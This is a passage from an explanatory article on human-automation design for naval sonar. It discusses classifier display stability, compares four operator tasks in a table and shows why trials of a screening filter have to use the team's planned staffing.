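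A sonar classifier could be unstable in the same way. Suppose its estimate that a contact is a trawler goes through 48%, 52%, 49%, 53%, 56% and 58%, with "merchant" as the only alternative. A display that always shows the likelier label would change three times. Larwood and colleagues mention the standard remedy of requiring a larger change before switching. But a display that switched only at 60% would show "merchant" throughout, even though the last three estimates favour a trawler. Showing both candidates with their estimates avoids having to choose between a label that flickers and one that lags behind the estimates.

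The method is a useful way to find questions for a trial. It does not show how likely each failure is. Larwood and colleagues have published only the invented example, so there is no evidence yet that the method finds more problems than an experienced designer would.

### Four tasks compared

The table applies these points to four sonar tasks. All its entries are illustrative, including what operators might say.

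| Task | What interviews might say | What to measure | Aid that would follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening routine contacts | Little, because merchant ships are "easy" | Dangerous contacts that the whole team misses, with and without screening | If the team misses fewer, a filter that lets operators reopen hidden contacts. If not, a list sorted by urgency that hides nothing. |
| Flagging a changed contact | Operators keep propeller rates in their heads and may notice changes late | How soon operators and software notice known changes, and false alerts per watch | If software is faster with few false alerts, an alert. If false alerts are common, a graph alone. |
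| Naming a vessel type | This is hard, and the cues are difficult to describe | Accuracy of operators, software and both together on the same new vessels, including unknown types | If software is often right when operators are wrong, a shortlist with reasons. If both fail on the same vessels, a display of what evidence would separate the candidates. |
| Questioning an early label | Expectations from a briefing can delay a second look | How long wrong labels last, and how often a prompt makes operators abandon a right one | If prompts shorten errors at little cost, a prompt that lists the contrary evidence. If they unsettle right labels, a record of the rejected candidates without a prompt. |

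Flagging changes in a contact's sound looks like a better first project than naming its vessel type, though operators would probably put naming at or near the top of a list of hard tasks. To flag changes, the software only has to compare a contact's current sound with its recent sound, so it needs no library of foreign vessels and is less affected by a new hydrophone. The main risk is false alerts, because movement through different layers of water can alter the sound when the ship has not changed. A team could measure how often this happens using recordings of merchant ships whose speed is known from radio broadcasts.

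If the classifier suggested an early label, such as "merchant", it is a poor choice for questioning that label, because it is likely to repeat its own mistake. A prompt based on other evidence, such as the contact's movements, would be more independent.

Screening shows why the measurements have to cover the team as well as the software. Suppose there are 1,000 contacts, 50 of them trawlers, and operators without an aid miss five of the trawlers. A filter hides 700 contacts, including two trawlers. If operators use the extra time to listen more carefully, they might miss only one of the other 48, so the team misses three in all. But if the navy cuts the team until the remaining operators are as busy as before, they would miss about five of the 48, and the total rises to about seven. The filter and its error rate are the same in both cases, so a trial will give the right answer only if it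 uses the staffing the navy plans.
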